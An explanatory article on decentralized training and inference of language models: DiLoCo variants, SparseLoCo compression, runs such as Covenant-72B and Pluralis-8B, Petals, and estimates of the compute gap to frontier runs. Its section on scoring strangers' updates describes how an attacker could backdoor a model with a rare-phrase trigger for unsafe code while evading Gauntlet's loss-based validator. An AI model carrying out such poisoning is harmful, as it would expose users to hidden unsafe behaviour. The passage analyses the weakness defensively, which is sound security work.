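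They suspected that averaging would harm larger models less. Charles and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, after training on the same number of tokens. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two replicas, DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters.

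### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but its nodes send every parameter at once, stop training until the exchange is over, and then leave their links idle for hundreds of steps. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments of about three layers. With two fragments, each exchanged every 100 steps, the nodes would exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. A model with 24 layers has about eight fragments, so it needs about an eighth of the peak bandwidth.

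The nodes also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined version arrives, each node mixes it with its own newer version, for example by averaging the two. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. If a step takes five seconds, ten steps leave 50 seconds for the transfer, so a latency of a tenth of a second hardly matters.

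The researchers also shortened each number to 4 bits and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. Total traffic fell from 441 terabytes to 1.1 terabytes. Exchanging data every 100 steps cut traffic by a factor of 100, and the shorter numbers cut it by another factor of 4. The loss was 2.66, compared with 2.67 for ordinary training.

Ordinary training would take an estimated 109 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, while Streaming DiLoCo would take 53 minutes. With unlimited bandwidth, both would take about 40 minutes. The main Streaming DiLoCo experiments used only two replicas, so they are weak evidence about runs with many.

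The parts of this method also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which the nodes kept training for five steps during each exchange but didn't divide the model into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

### Fewer bits and fewer numbers

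Rounding numbers to fewer bits is called quantization. Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit format has one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so it allows at most 16 different values. The nodes round their changes only for transmission and add them in 32 bits, and the researchers found no drop in quality. But using fewer than 4 bits can badly hurt quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that in a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09% compared with 16, while 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%.

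Nodes can also send only some of the numbers, which engineers call sparsification. Douillard and colleagues tried this for Streaming DiLoCo and found it significantly worse than rounding, especially when they chose the numbers at random. If nodes send only the largest changes, a parameter can change by a small amount in the same direction every round without the other replicas ever receiving the change.

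With error feedback, a node saves whatever it has not sent and adds it to the next round's change. Suppose nodes send only changes larger than 1, and a parameter changes by 0.3 per round. Without error feedback, the node never sends the change. With it, the saved amount grows from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, and in the fourth round the node sends 1.2.

### SparseLoCo and the traffic for one model

SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's rounds with quantization, sparsification and error feedback. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the settings they used for a model with 72 billion parameters. Each node trains alone for 30 steps, calculates its change Δᵢ, and adds what it saved from earlier rounds, e:

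message = round(largest(0.95e + Δᵢ))

new e = 0.95e + Δᵢ − message

Here "largest" keeps the 64 numbers with the largest magnitudes in each block of 4,096 and sets the rest to zero, and "round" shortens each kept number to 2 bits. The nodes then average the messages and subtract the average from the shared parameters.

The saved amount includes rounding errors as well as unsent numbers. This probably helps explain why 2 bits were enough for SparseLoCo even though they failed in the test without error feedback. The factor of 0.95 halves old leftovers in about 14 rounds, so most of a small change disappears if it waits for dozens of rounds, although Lidin and his co-authors write that error feedback avoids information loss.

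For each number it sends, a node must also send its position in the block, which takes 12 bits because 2¹² is 4,096. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a reduction of 146 times. The table shows what one node would upload during 30 training steps, counting each number once. (An ordinary all-reduce sends about twice as much.)

| Method | Upload per 30 steps | Time at 60 Mbit/s |
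|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at every step, 32 bits per number | 8,640 GB | 13 days |
| One exchange per 30 steps, 32 bits | 288 GB | 11 hours |
| One exchange per 30 steps, 4 bits | 36 GB | 80 minutes |
| SparseLoCo | 2 GB | 4 minutes |

SparseLoCo thus cuts uploads by a factor of almost 4,400. Downloads shrink less. In an ordinary all-reduce, each node receives only the finished sum. With SparseLoCo, each node sends a different selection of numbers, and in this run each node downloaded the messages of all the others. With 20 nodes, each one downloads about 19 times as much as it uploads. Downloads grow with the number of participants unless a server adds up the messages first.

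### Learners that do not wait for each other

With DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, all replicas still have to reach each exchange together, so one slow or broken replica can delay the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which a Google team published in April 2026, removes this requirement. The team compares this to the tradeoff in the CAP theorem, because the method gives up consistency between the replicas to keep the system available.

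A learner is a replica on its own group of chips, and it trains without ever waiting for another learner. A central program, the synchronizer, runs on ordinary processors. In the experiments the team divided the model into 24 fragments, and the synchronizer handled one fragment at every step:

- It collects the fragment from the learners that are ready. In most experiments one learner was enough.
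- If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more learners. The team calls this the grace window.
- It averages the changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens since their last update. It then applies the outer optimizer and sends out the new fragment.
- Each learner replaces its own copy when the fragment arrives, about two steps after the exchange began.

The grace window helps when some learners are faster than others. The team mixed two generations of Google's AI chips and added further differences in speed. Waiting for all eight learners reduced useful computing time to 84%. Acting on one learner's update as soon as it arrived raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace window, useful time stayed at 100% and the score was 37.0.

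The team also simulated failures in very large systems, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of computing capacity that does useful work. An "elastic" system can continue with fewer chips after a failure, but it must first pause to reorganize.

| System | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
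|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Eight learners with 150,000 chips each, or 1.2 million in total, do as well as one elastic system with 150,000 chips, because a failure interrupts only the learner where it happens. Salpekar and colleagues' system at Meta confines failures in a similar way, but its replicas still exchange gradients at every step.

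To see how failures affect the model, the researchers applied the simulated failures to real training runs on far fewer chips. With failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, a model with 5 billion parameters trained with eight learners scored 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism. These differences are small, and the failures had no clear effect on quality.

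Decoupled DiLoCo also needs much less bandwidth. For the 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers, with one-second steps, the team calculated that ordinary training needs 183 Gbit/s to spend 90% of its time computing. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3 Gbit/s, or 0.75 Gbit/s with 4-bit numbers. Five-second steps would reduce that to 0.15 Gbit/s, two and a half times a home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

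In a real test, the researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as in a single data center, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was at least 10 to 20 times slower. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

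### Compressing a pipeline

All these methods require a complete copy of the model at every site, which rules out most home computers. Ordinary training usually keeps three numbers in memory for each parameter: the parameter and two running averages. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that is 864 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. DiLoCo keeps five numbers per parameter, although a computer can move some of them out of GPU memory when they aren't in use.

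Pipeline parallelism avoids this problem, but its nodes send each other lists of numbers that are too long for slow connections. Pluralis Research, a company that works on training over the Internet, developed a method called Protocol Models to shorten these lists by up to a factor of 100. According to Epoch AI, the method constrains the lists to a small subspace.

A sheet of paper in a room is a simple example of a subspace. Any point on it has three coordinates in the room, but two are enough for someone who knows where the sheet is. Similarly, suppose a list x of 4,096 numbers always equals U × c, where U is a table that both nodes already have and c is a list of 40 numbers. The sender transmits c, and the receiver calculates x exactly. In the backward pass, the sender needs only the gradient for c, which also has 40 numbers. However, layers can no longer pass on arbitrary lists, which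 could limit what the model learns.

Pipeline traffic for the simplified 120-billion-parameter model took 7 hours per step at 60 Mbit/s. Reducing that traffic a hundredfold would cut the time to about 4 minutes, much of which could overlap with computing.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) combined compressed pipelines with local training steps. They split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and put copies of each stage on several computers, called workers. Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, sent each microbatch through one worker per stage, giving faster workers more to do and avoiding any that had failed. Workers with the same stage took their own training steps and occasionally averaged a small fraction of their parameters in the background.

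In tests on models with about 1 billion parameters, training worked even when workers' speeds differed by a factor of ten. Results became worse when fewer than about 85% of the workers took part in the averaging, but recovered once the failing workers were gone. In the full run, the loss stayed close to that of a centralized run, but the system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a centralized cluster of H100s.

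### How much extra computing does it take?

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper mentions a 2025 experiment by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo gave worse results than ordinary data-parallel training. Even a small difference in loss can take much more computing to make up. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, reducing the loss by 1% takes about 23% more computing, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

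From their data, Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, training on 10,000 nodes would take about 6 times as much compute as centralized training (10,000 ≈ 8^4.4, and 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6). Epoch AI presents this as a naive extrapolation.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The same rule gives quite different results with other estimates from the same experiments:

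| Basis for the estimate | Factor at 8 replicas | Factor at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured losses at 2.4 billion parameters, compared with ordinary training | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.5 | 6 |
| One formula fitted to all model sizes and numbers of replicas | 1.6 | 9 |

The penalty also depends on the size of the model. At 35 million parameters, the measured losses imply a factor of 2.2 for eight replicas. The penalty could disappear for a very large model if the improvement with size continued, but the formulas are not accurate enough to establish this. The formulas fitted separately to each number of replicas predict that, at 10 billion parameters, four replicas will have a loss about 0.3% lower than ordinary training. When the researchers trained such a model, its loss was about 0.3% higher.

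Extrapolating to more replicas is even riskier, because Charles and his co-authors tested no more than eight. They compared how well four formulas predicted results left out of the fitting. In the most accurate formula, the exponent changes in proportion to the number of replicas, so at 10,000 replicas it would give a far larger penalty than Epoch AI's rule.

The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 64 replicas, and each replica took the same number of steps regardless of how many there were. Going from 16 to 64 replicas therefore quadrupled the total computation, but perplexity barely changed. It rose from 14.91 to 14.96 when the replicas had different kinds of data, and fell from 15.02 to 14.95 when they had similar data. This is a smaller benefit than Epoch AI's rule would suggest, though a model with only 150 million parameters may have had little left to learn.

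There is also a practical limit on the number of nodes. In the 72-billion-parameter run, each node processed about 390,000 tokens per step. At that rate, 10,000 nodes would get through the run's 1.1 trillion tokens in 280 steps, with time for only nine exchanges. Smaller batches would allow more steps. But by Charles and colleagues' formula, the best total batch for 10,000 replicas is only 23 times as large as for one, so each replica would get less than 1/400 of the batch that a single replica would use. Douillard and colleagues warn that overly small batches make the replicas' training unstable.

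The estimate of 6 for 10,000 replicas is therefore little more than a guess, but 10,000 nodes don't have to hold that many replicas. If 500 nodes shared each one, there would be only 20 replicas, and Epoch AI's rule would give a factor of 1.8. The nodes sharing a replica would then have to exchange data at every step, using either fast links or a compressed pipeline.

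## How large a model has been trained over the Internet?

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, is the largest model, measured by training compute, that strangers are known to have trained together over the Internet. At most 20 nodes contributed to any one update, so the penalty for using 10,000 replicas is still theoretical. Each node had at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-center GPUs. Projects use the word "decentralized" both for runs like this and for training on consumer hardware, which has so far produced much smaller models.

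### Volunteers and a Bengali model

Early volunteer projects mostly avoided communication between computers. MLC@Home, for example, had volunteers train many small models separately. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes how 40 volunteers trained a single Bengali language model, sahajBERT. They contributed 91 devices, including their own computers and free cloud services, and usually 15 to 35 were active at once. The organizers added 16 cloud GPUs. Training took 8 days and was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s, a data-center GPU of the time.

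SahajBERT keeps messages small by using the same parameters in every layer. It has only 17 million parameters to exchange but does as much arithmetic as a much larger network. Even so, an average device sent and received about 7 gigabytes per hour. SahajBERT sorted Bengali news articles by topic with 92% accuracy, compared with 90% for XLM-R, a 560-million-parameter model that covers 100 languages and was trained on 500 data-center GPUs. XLM-R was about one percentage point better at finding names in text.

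Only people on an approved list could take part. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), the system assumed that every gradient they sent was correct.

### Two runs on data-center GPUs

In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that up to 14 nodes at a time, on three continents, trained it on 1 trillion tokens. Each node had eight H100 GPUs. The nodes came from 30 providers, and Prime Intellect (2024) lists among them companies such as Hugging Face and people using pseudonyms.

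The nodes used DiLoCo, exchanging 8-bit numbers after every 100 training steps. They trained alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronized for 1 to 7 minutes, depending on where they were. They spent 96% of their time computing when all were in the United States and 83% when they were on several continents. The connections between them carried 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s, at least eight times a home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

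Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. It was seven times as large, but SparseLoCo's compression kept the exchanges short. Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the nodes spent about 94% of the time computing. An average of 17 nodes contributed to each update, and at least 70 took part at some point in the run. At that rate, processing 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days.

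Lidin and his co-authors give bandwidth limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, which don't fit the size of the messages. With 20 nodes, each one has to download 19 messages of about 2 gigabytes, which would take 10 minutes at 500 Mbit/s. To finish in 70 seconds, a node needs more than 4 Gbit/s. The figures would fit if the limits were in megabytes per second. A good home connection could provide the speeds as stated, but at the higher speeds few homes could have hosted a node, even if their owners had bought the GPUs.

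0G Labs (2026), a company that builds blockchain software for AI, makes a rival claim to the record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections. A parameter count doesn't show how much training a model received, or whether independent owners supplied the nodes. The company began training the model again in public in March 2026 and promised to release the parameters and test results.

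### How good are the models?

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, with 2 in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and 4 in the backward pass. Covenant-72B therefore took about 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table uses this rule to compare models that Lidin and colleagues tested in the same way. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose the right continuation of a passage.

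| Model | Where trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Internet | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | one cluster | 0.8 × 10²³ | 41.7% | 45.1% | 76.2% |
| Consilience, 40 billion | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
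| K2, 65 billion | one cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | one cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as two models trained with more computation. Consilience, from Nous Research, was trained with almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but did no better than guessing on the MMLU benchmark. However, the version tested came from an unfinished project.

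These comparisons can't show how much the slow connections reduced quality, because the models also had different training data. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting text. Covenant-72B's training ended with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of it examples of following instructions. Better data could have made up for a loss caused by infrequent exchanges. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in a single cluster.

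A commenter pointed out in a discussion of *INTELLECT-1 Release* that INTELLECT-1 has the same problem. In Prime Intellect's earlier comparison, which used a model with 1.1 billion parameters, four nodes needed about 20% more computing to match a single cluster. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters.

### Training on consumer GPUs

Pluralis Research tried a harder case between May 14 and June 23, 2026, when it trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues put the compute at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 used and a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B used. Outsiders contributed 330 nodes, each with a single GPU, and about 60 were connected at a time. Of these nodes, 55% had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), and most of the others had workstation cards or the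 L40S, a data-center card.

Many of these nodes were probably not home PCs. Pluralis required 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and the median node had 504, which is typical of a server. It also required download speeds of at least 200 Mbit/s and latency of at most 80 milliseconds. The median download speed was 703 Mbit/s, more than seven times SpeedOf.Me's figure for desktop computers worldwide.

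Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. It ran the first and last of the seven pipeline stages entirely on its own cloud nodes, which had 30% of the system's total capacity. It also kept four nodes in each of the five middle stages. If those had the same kind of GPU as its other nodes, Pluralis provided more than half the total capacity.

Once a contributor met the minimum bandwidth, a faster connection made no difference to how much work its node did. But latency seemed to matter, as nodes with the lowest latency processed 98 batches per minute, compared with 58 for those with the highest. Part of this difference came from the hardware, because the L40S cards, which did the most work, were mostly in the low-latency group.

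The run's training loss stayed close to that of a run on a reliable cluster. That second run used the same compression and stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison is good evidence that unreliable nodes did little harm during those steps, but it doesn't show how much the compression hurt training or how well the finished model performs.

Smaller attempts continue, such as CrowdGPT in December 2026.

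### Nodes that leave or fall behind

Jaghouar and colleagues' software had every node send a signal every two seconds and removed any node that was silent for six seconds. If a node failed during an exchange, the others tried again without it. A new node had to copy the current model from another node, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and the rest of the network paused training during the copy. When the other nodes kept training instead, the error rose slightly once the new node joined. New nodes arrived only every few days, so the team preferred to pause.

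Pluralis couldn't do this, because nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. A new contributor usually started with an outdated copy of its stage, and averaging that copy with the others would have pulled the shared parameters backward. So for 400 steps, the node received averages without contributing to them. For another 100 steps, it processed training data to update its optimizer's records, but its parameters still didn't count toward the average. The whole process took about seven hours.

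The software gave slow nodes less work. A node that failed to complete two out of three rounds of averaging shut itself down. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once, and the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

Covenant-72B relied on spare nodes. On average, 24 nodes submitted updates in each round and the system used those from 17, so another node could quickly replace one that left.

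### Scoring strangers' updates

A node can also harm a model by sending a bad update, by mistake or on purpose. The RSA-129 project could check each relation exactly with a short calculation, but no such test exists for a change to 72 billion parameters. SETI@home's method of duplicating all the work would at least double the computation, and it would have to allow for small differences between results, because two GPUs that are working correctly can round the same sums differently.

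INTELLECT-1 and Consilience avoided much of the problem by admitting only approved participants. Covenant-72B let anyone with suitable hardware join and used a scoring system called Gauntlet. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants for computing. In each round, a program called the validator decides which updates to use:

1. It checks that each node is active and has the current version of the model.
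2. For some of the nodes, it measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies the node's update, and measures the loss again. A useful update lowers the loss.
3. It repeats this test on text that the node was supposed to train on and on text that it was not. If the update helps more with the unassigned text, the node gets a negative score.
4. It combines the results with the node's record from earlier rounds and selects the best updates, up to 20.

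The third step is meant to catch nodes that copy. Suppose an honest node's update lowers the loss by 0.004 on its assigned text, which the node has just trained on, and by 0.002 on other text. A second node that submits a copy of that update has no such advantage on its own assigned text. The copy might lower the loss by 0.002 there and by 0.003 on other text, which would give the second node a negative score. Chance could favor the copy in another round, so a single test is weak evidence and the record over many rounds matters.

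Before averaging, the system also scales each update relative to the median update size. Otherwise, a node could outweigh all the others by multiplying its update by a thousand. With 17 updates of equal size, each contributes about 6% of the average.

### What the scoring can miss

The validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text, so it can't detect harm that doesn't appear in that sample. An attacker could do the assigned training and also train the model to write unsafe code whenever a prompt contains a certain rare phrase. The update would still lower the loss on ordinary text. Unless the sample included the phrase, the attacker would get a good score and be paid.

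Averaging weakens such an attack but doesn't rule it out. An attacker could push the model slightly in the same direction over thousands of rounds, or run several nodes under different names. Three nodes out of 17 would control about 18% of the average. The validator also tests only some nodes in each round, so a node with a good record could occasionally send a harmful update that goes untested. Participants also have to trust the validator, because whoever controls it can choose which updates enter the model.

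The scoring rule creates these weaknesses, but that doesn't mean anyone exploited them. Testing the finished model for hidden behavior would help, but testers would need to guess what might trigger it.

Pluralis instead checked the software. A central service admitted a node only if it ran an unmodified version of the program, then gave it a signed credential that other nodes could verify. The credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could exclude a node by refusing to renew its credential. The check stops casual tampering, but the owner of a computer controls everything on it and might find a way to fake it. Unmodified software can also produce wrong numbers on a faulty GPU.

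### The gap to the largest models

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the Internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in Internet runs had grown faster since 2020, by about 20 times a year compared with 5 times for the largest models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in five and a half years.

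The gap matters to governments because many proposals for regulating AI assume that the most powerful models come from a few large data centers, which are easy to monitor.

The gap between the largest training runs over the Internet and those of AI companies probably grew in 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest of the year's Internet runs described here, used an amount of compute within the range that Epoch AI gave for earlier ones. If Internet runs had grown 20 times, the largest would have used about 10²⁵ FLOP. AI companies rarely publish the compute of their largest runs, but a run with five times the compute of Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷. A run of that size is plausible, since Microsoft's site near Atlanta could complete it in about three months at the 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second that Epoch AI estimated in December 2025.

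| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Estimated gap to the largest run of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 5,000 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | about 40,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | about 80,000 times |

One year without a new record doesn't prove that the trend has ended, because a single large run could restore it. But even if the gap again shrank by a factor of four each year, closing a 5,000-fold gap would take about six years.

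### Why Epoch AI doubts it will close this decade

Epoch AI expects that existing methods, used together, would allow much larger runs, and it doesn't consider bandwidth the main obstacle. It doubts whether the projects can bring together enough GPUs.

The world has plenty of AI chips. Epoch AI put the total stock in December 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centers each had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. At 30% of peak speed, about 3.4% of the stock could perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. But most of these chips belong to companies that bought them for their own work or to rent out. A company that can afford a large run can also build a data center, where training is more efficient, so Epoch AI expects only smaller companies to train over the Internet.

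To estimate how many chips such projects might attract, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks:

- **Folding@home.** A network with its peak speed of April 2020 could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as GPT-4's training took. This is optimistic, because that speed was a pandemic peak and counted GPU work generously.
- **Bitcoin.** Its participants own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for an AI data center that uses a gigawatt of power and could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train neural networks, so the comparison only shows how much people may invest when a network pays them.

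From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that runs over the Internet could grow by another 50 to 5,000 times, and could keep growing rapidly for three to six years. Three to six years seems too long, because at 20 times a year, growth of 5,000 times takes less than three years. Starting from Covenant-72B, that much growth would lead to a run of 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size estimated for the largest run in late 2026. By the time a run over the Internet reached that size, the largest runs would be far ahead again if they kept growing fivefold each year.

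The projects may also have started from a lower level than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated the effective speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 of a leading data center's. But the network's training run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 80 days, an average of 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which is less than 1/4,000 of the data center's speed.

### What advocates answer

In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), Jake Brukhman argues that critics of training over the Internet have repeatedly been wrong, first calling it impossible, then too expensive, then unsuitable for serious models. He cites Epoch AI's growth rates as evidence that the gap is closing. The technical progress is real, but those rates cover the years before 2026, and the runs of 2026 fell short of them.

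He also overstates what the recent runs achieved. He writes that Pluralis-8B used thousands of GPUs and that both it and Covenant-72B ran entirely outside corporate data centers. Pluralis-8B had 330 contributing nodes over the whole run, and Pluralis's own nodes were in a data center. Covenant-72B's nodes each needed eight or more B200s, which are GPUs built for data centers.

His economic argument is stronger. People have already bought their computers, so a network that uses them doesn't have to pay for a new building and its cooling system. It can also draw electricity in many places, whereas a large data center needs an enormous supply at one site. If contributors receive a share of what a model earns, the network could attract far more hardware than goodwill alone would. Avraham and colleagues designed their system partly for this purpose. Each contributor holds only one stage of the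 model, so nobody can simply copy the whole model and use it without paying the others.

Pluralis easily found contributors for its small run. Computers at 612 Internet addresses tried to join, and only 208 were ever admitted, mostly because all the places were taken. But a network thousands of times larger would have to compete for GPUs with everyone else who wants to rent them. Pluralis's system was only 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s, so to spend the same amount per token, it could pay only 63% as much for computing capacity. It therefore needs owners whose GPUs would otherwise be idle or who will accept a lower price.

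Brukhman's other answer is that decentralized projects don't need to match the largest models. Biologists or materials scientists may want a smaller model trained for their own field, and a community with the right data could build one. Epoch AI also expects these projects to produce useful open models that trail the largest ones. Such models would compete with the best open model a company has already released, which a community can download and adapt with far less computing than training a new one.

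## Can a trained model run, and keep learning, on scattered computers?

If a community downloads an open model that fits on one node, the network hardly matters for running it, because only text has to travel. A token is about 4 bytes of text, so a home connection with an upload speed of 40 Mbit/s could carry more than a million tokens per second, far more than a home computer can generate. If the model is too large for one node, the community must split its layers across several nodes in a pipeline, and every token has to pass through each node in turn.

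### What fits on one machine

The open model BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, which take up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits each. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) calculated that running it would take 44 home computers with 8 gigabytes of GPU memory each. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits halved that to 22, and the model's average score on three language tests barely changed (70.1% before, 70.3% after). A year later the group was using 4 bits per parameter for Llama 2, which shrank the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35.

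Smaller models have also improved. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, tested QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, against DeepSeek-R1, which is about 20 times as large. QwQ-32B scored 76.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 78.6% for DeepSeek-R1. It was slightly ahead on programming problems but five points behind on graduate-level science questions. At 4 bits per parameter, QwQ-32B takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming card with 24 gigabytes, while DeepSeek-R1 would need at least 14 such cards. (Rounding to 4 bits might lower the scores somewhat.)

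A node also needs memory for the text it is processing. Each layer compares a new token with all the earlier ones, using numbers it has already calculated for them and stored in a cache. For a model the size of GPT-3, the cache for 2,048 tokens takes up 9.6 gigabytes.

Splitting a model is therefore a last resort. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program for pooling computers that splits a model only if it is too big for any single machine. Otherwise, the program runs the model on the user's own machine or sends the request to another machine that has already loaded it.

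### Why a split model is slow

Suppose eight nodes each hold an eighth of a model's layers, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one node to the next. Each token crosses eight links, including the one from the last node back to the first. Even if the nodes compute instantly, each token takes 0.4 seconds, so a user gets at most 2.5 tokens per second and waits at least 200 seconds for a 500-token answer.

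More bandwidth would barely help. For a model the size of GPT-3, the list of numbers for one token is about 24 kilobytes, which a 40 Mbit/s link can send in 5 milliseconds.

Latency slows training much less than it slows generation, because the whole training text already exists and the nodes can pass thousands of tokens along together. Reading a 500-token text takes one trip through the eight nodes, while generating one takes 500 trips because each token depends on the ones before it.

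While one node works on a user's token, the other seven are free to work on other users' tokens. Each user would still get only 2.5 tokens per second, but eight users would get 20 in total, and 100 users would get 250 if the nodes could compute fast enough.

### Petals

Petals is a network of volunteers who run large models this way. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. Each server holds several consecutive layers. The user's own computer holds only the tables that convert tokens to lists of numbers and back, which make up less than 3% of BLOOM's parameters. The user's computer also measures the latency to the servers and picks the chain of servers it expects to be fastest. New servers take the layers where they would increase the network's total speed the most.

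When a server disconnects, its cache is lost, so the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server. A replacement server can rebuild the cache from that copy. In a test on a smaller model with four stages, each message had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Generating 1,024 tokens takes about 4,100 messages, so a system that starts over after every failure has less than a 2% chance of finishing on any one attempt. Such a system averaged 0.48 tokens per second, compared with 7.76 for Petals. Without failures, the system that starts over was faster, at 15.5 tokens per second compared with 10.7 for Petals.

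The table shows how many tokens of BLOOM's output one user received per second. The times are for a round trip.

| Servers | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, each with a data-center GPU | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 12 smaller ones | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.57 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made almost no difference. The higher latency added 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 seconds with twelve, or 70 to 80 milliseconds per server.

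In a real test of Petals, 14 servers across Europe and North America, with gaming and workstation cards, generated 0.83 tokens per second. Three data-center GPUs in one machine generated 2.46. Someone with a single GPU can keep the parameters in ordinary memory and load each layer as needed, but this gives at most 0.18 tokens per second. Petals was a clear improvement for people without a cluster, though still slow for conversation. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* gives later speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and up to 4 for Falcon (180 billion).

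With ten gaming cards on a fast network, Petals generated 1.65 tokens per second for a single user. When ten people used it at once, each got 1.17, so total output rose about sevenfold.

### Fewer stages and fewer trips

Newer systems are designed to shorten the chain. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses as few stages as possible for each copy of the model and spends the remaining GPUs on more copies. If eight GPUs can each hold half of a model, they can form four chains of two stages instead of one chain of eight. At 50 milliseconds per link, the minimum time per token then falls from 0.4 seconds to 0.1. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model on seven gaming cards in separate data centers, about 10 milliseconds apart, Parallax completed up to 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system. The average gain over all tests was smaller, a factor of 1.58.

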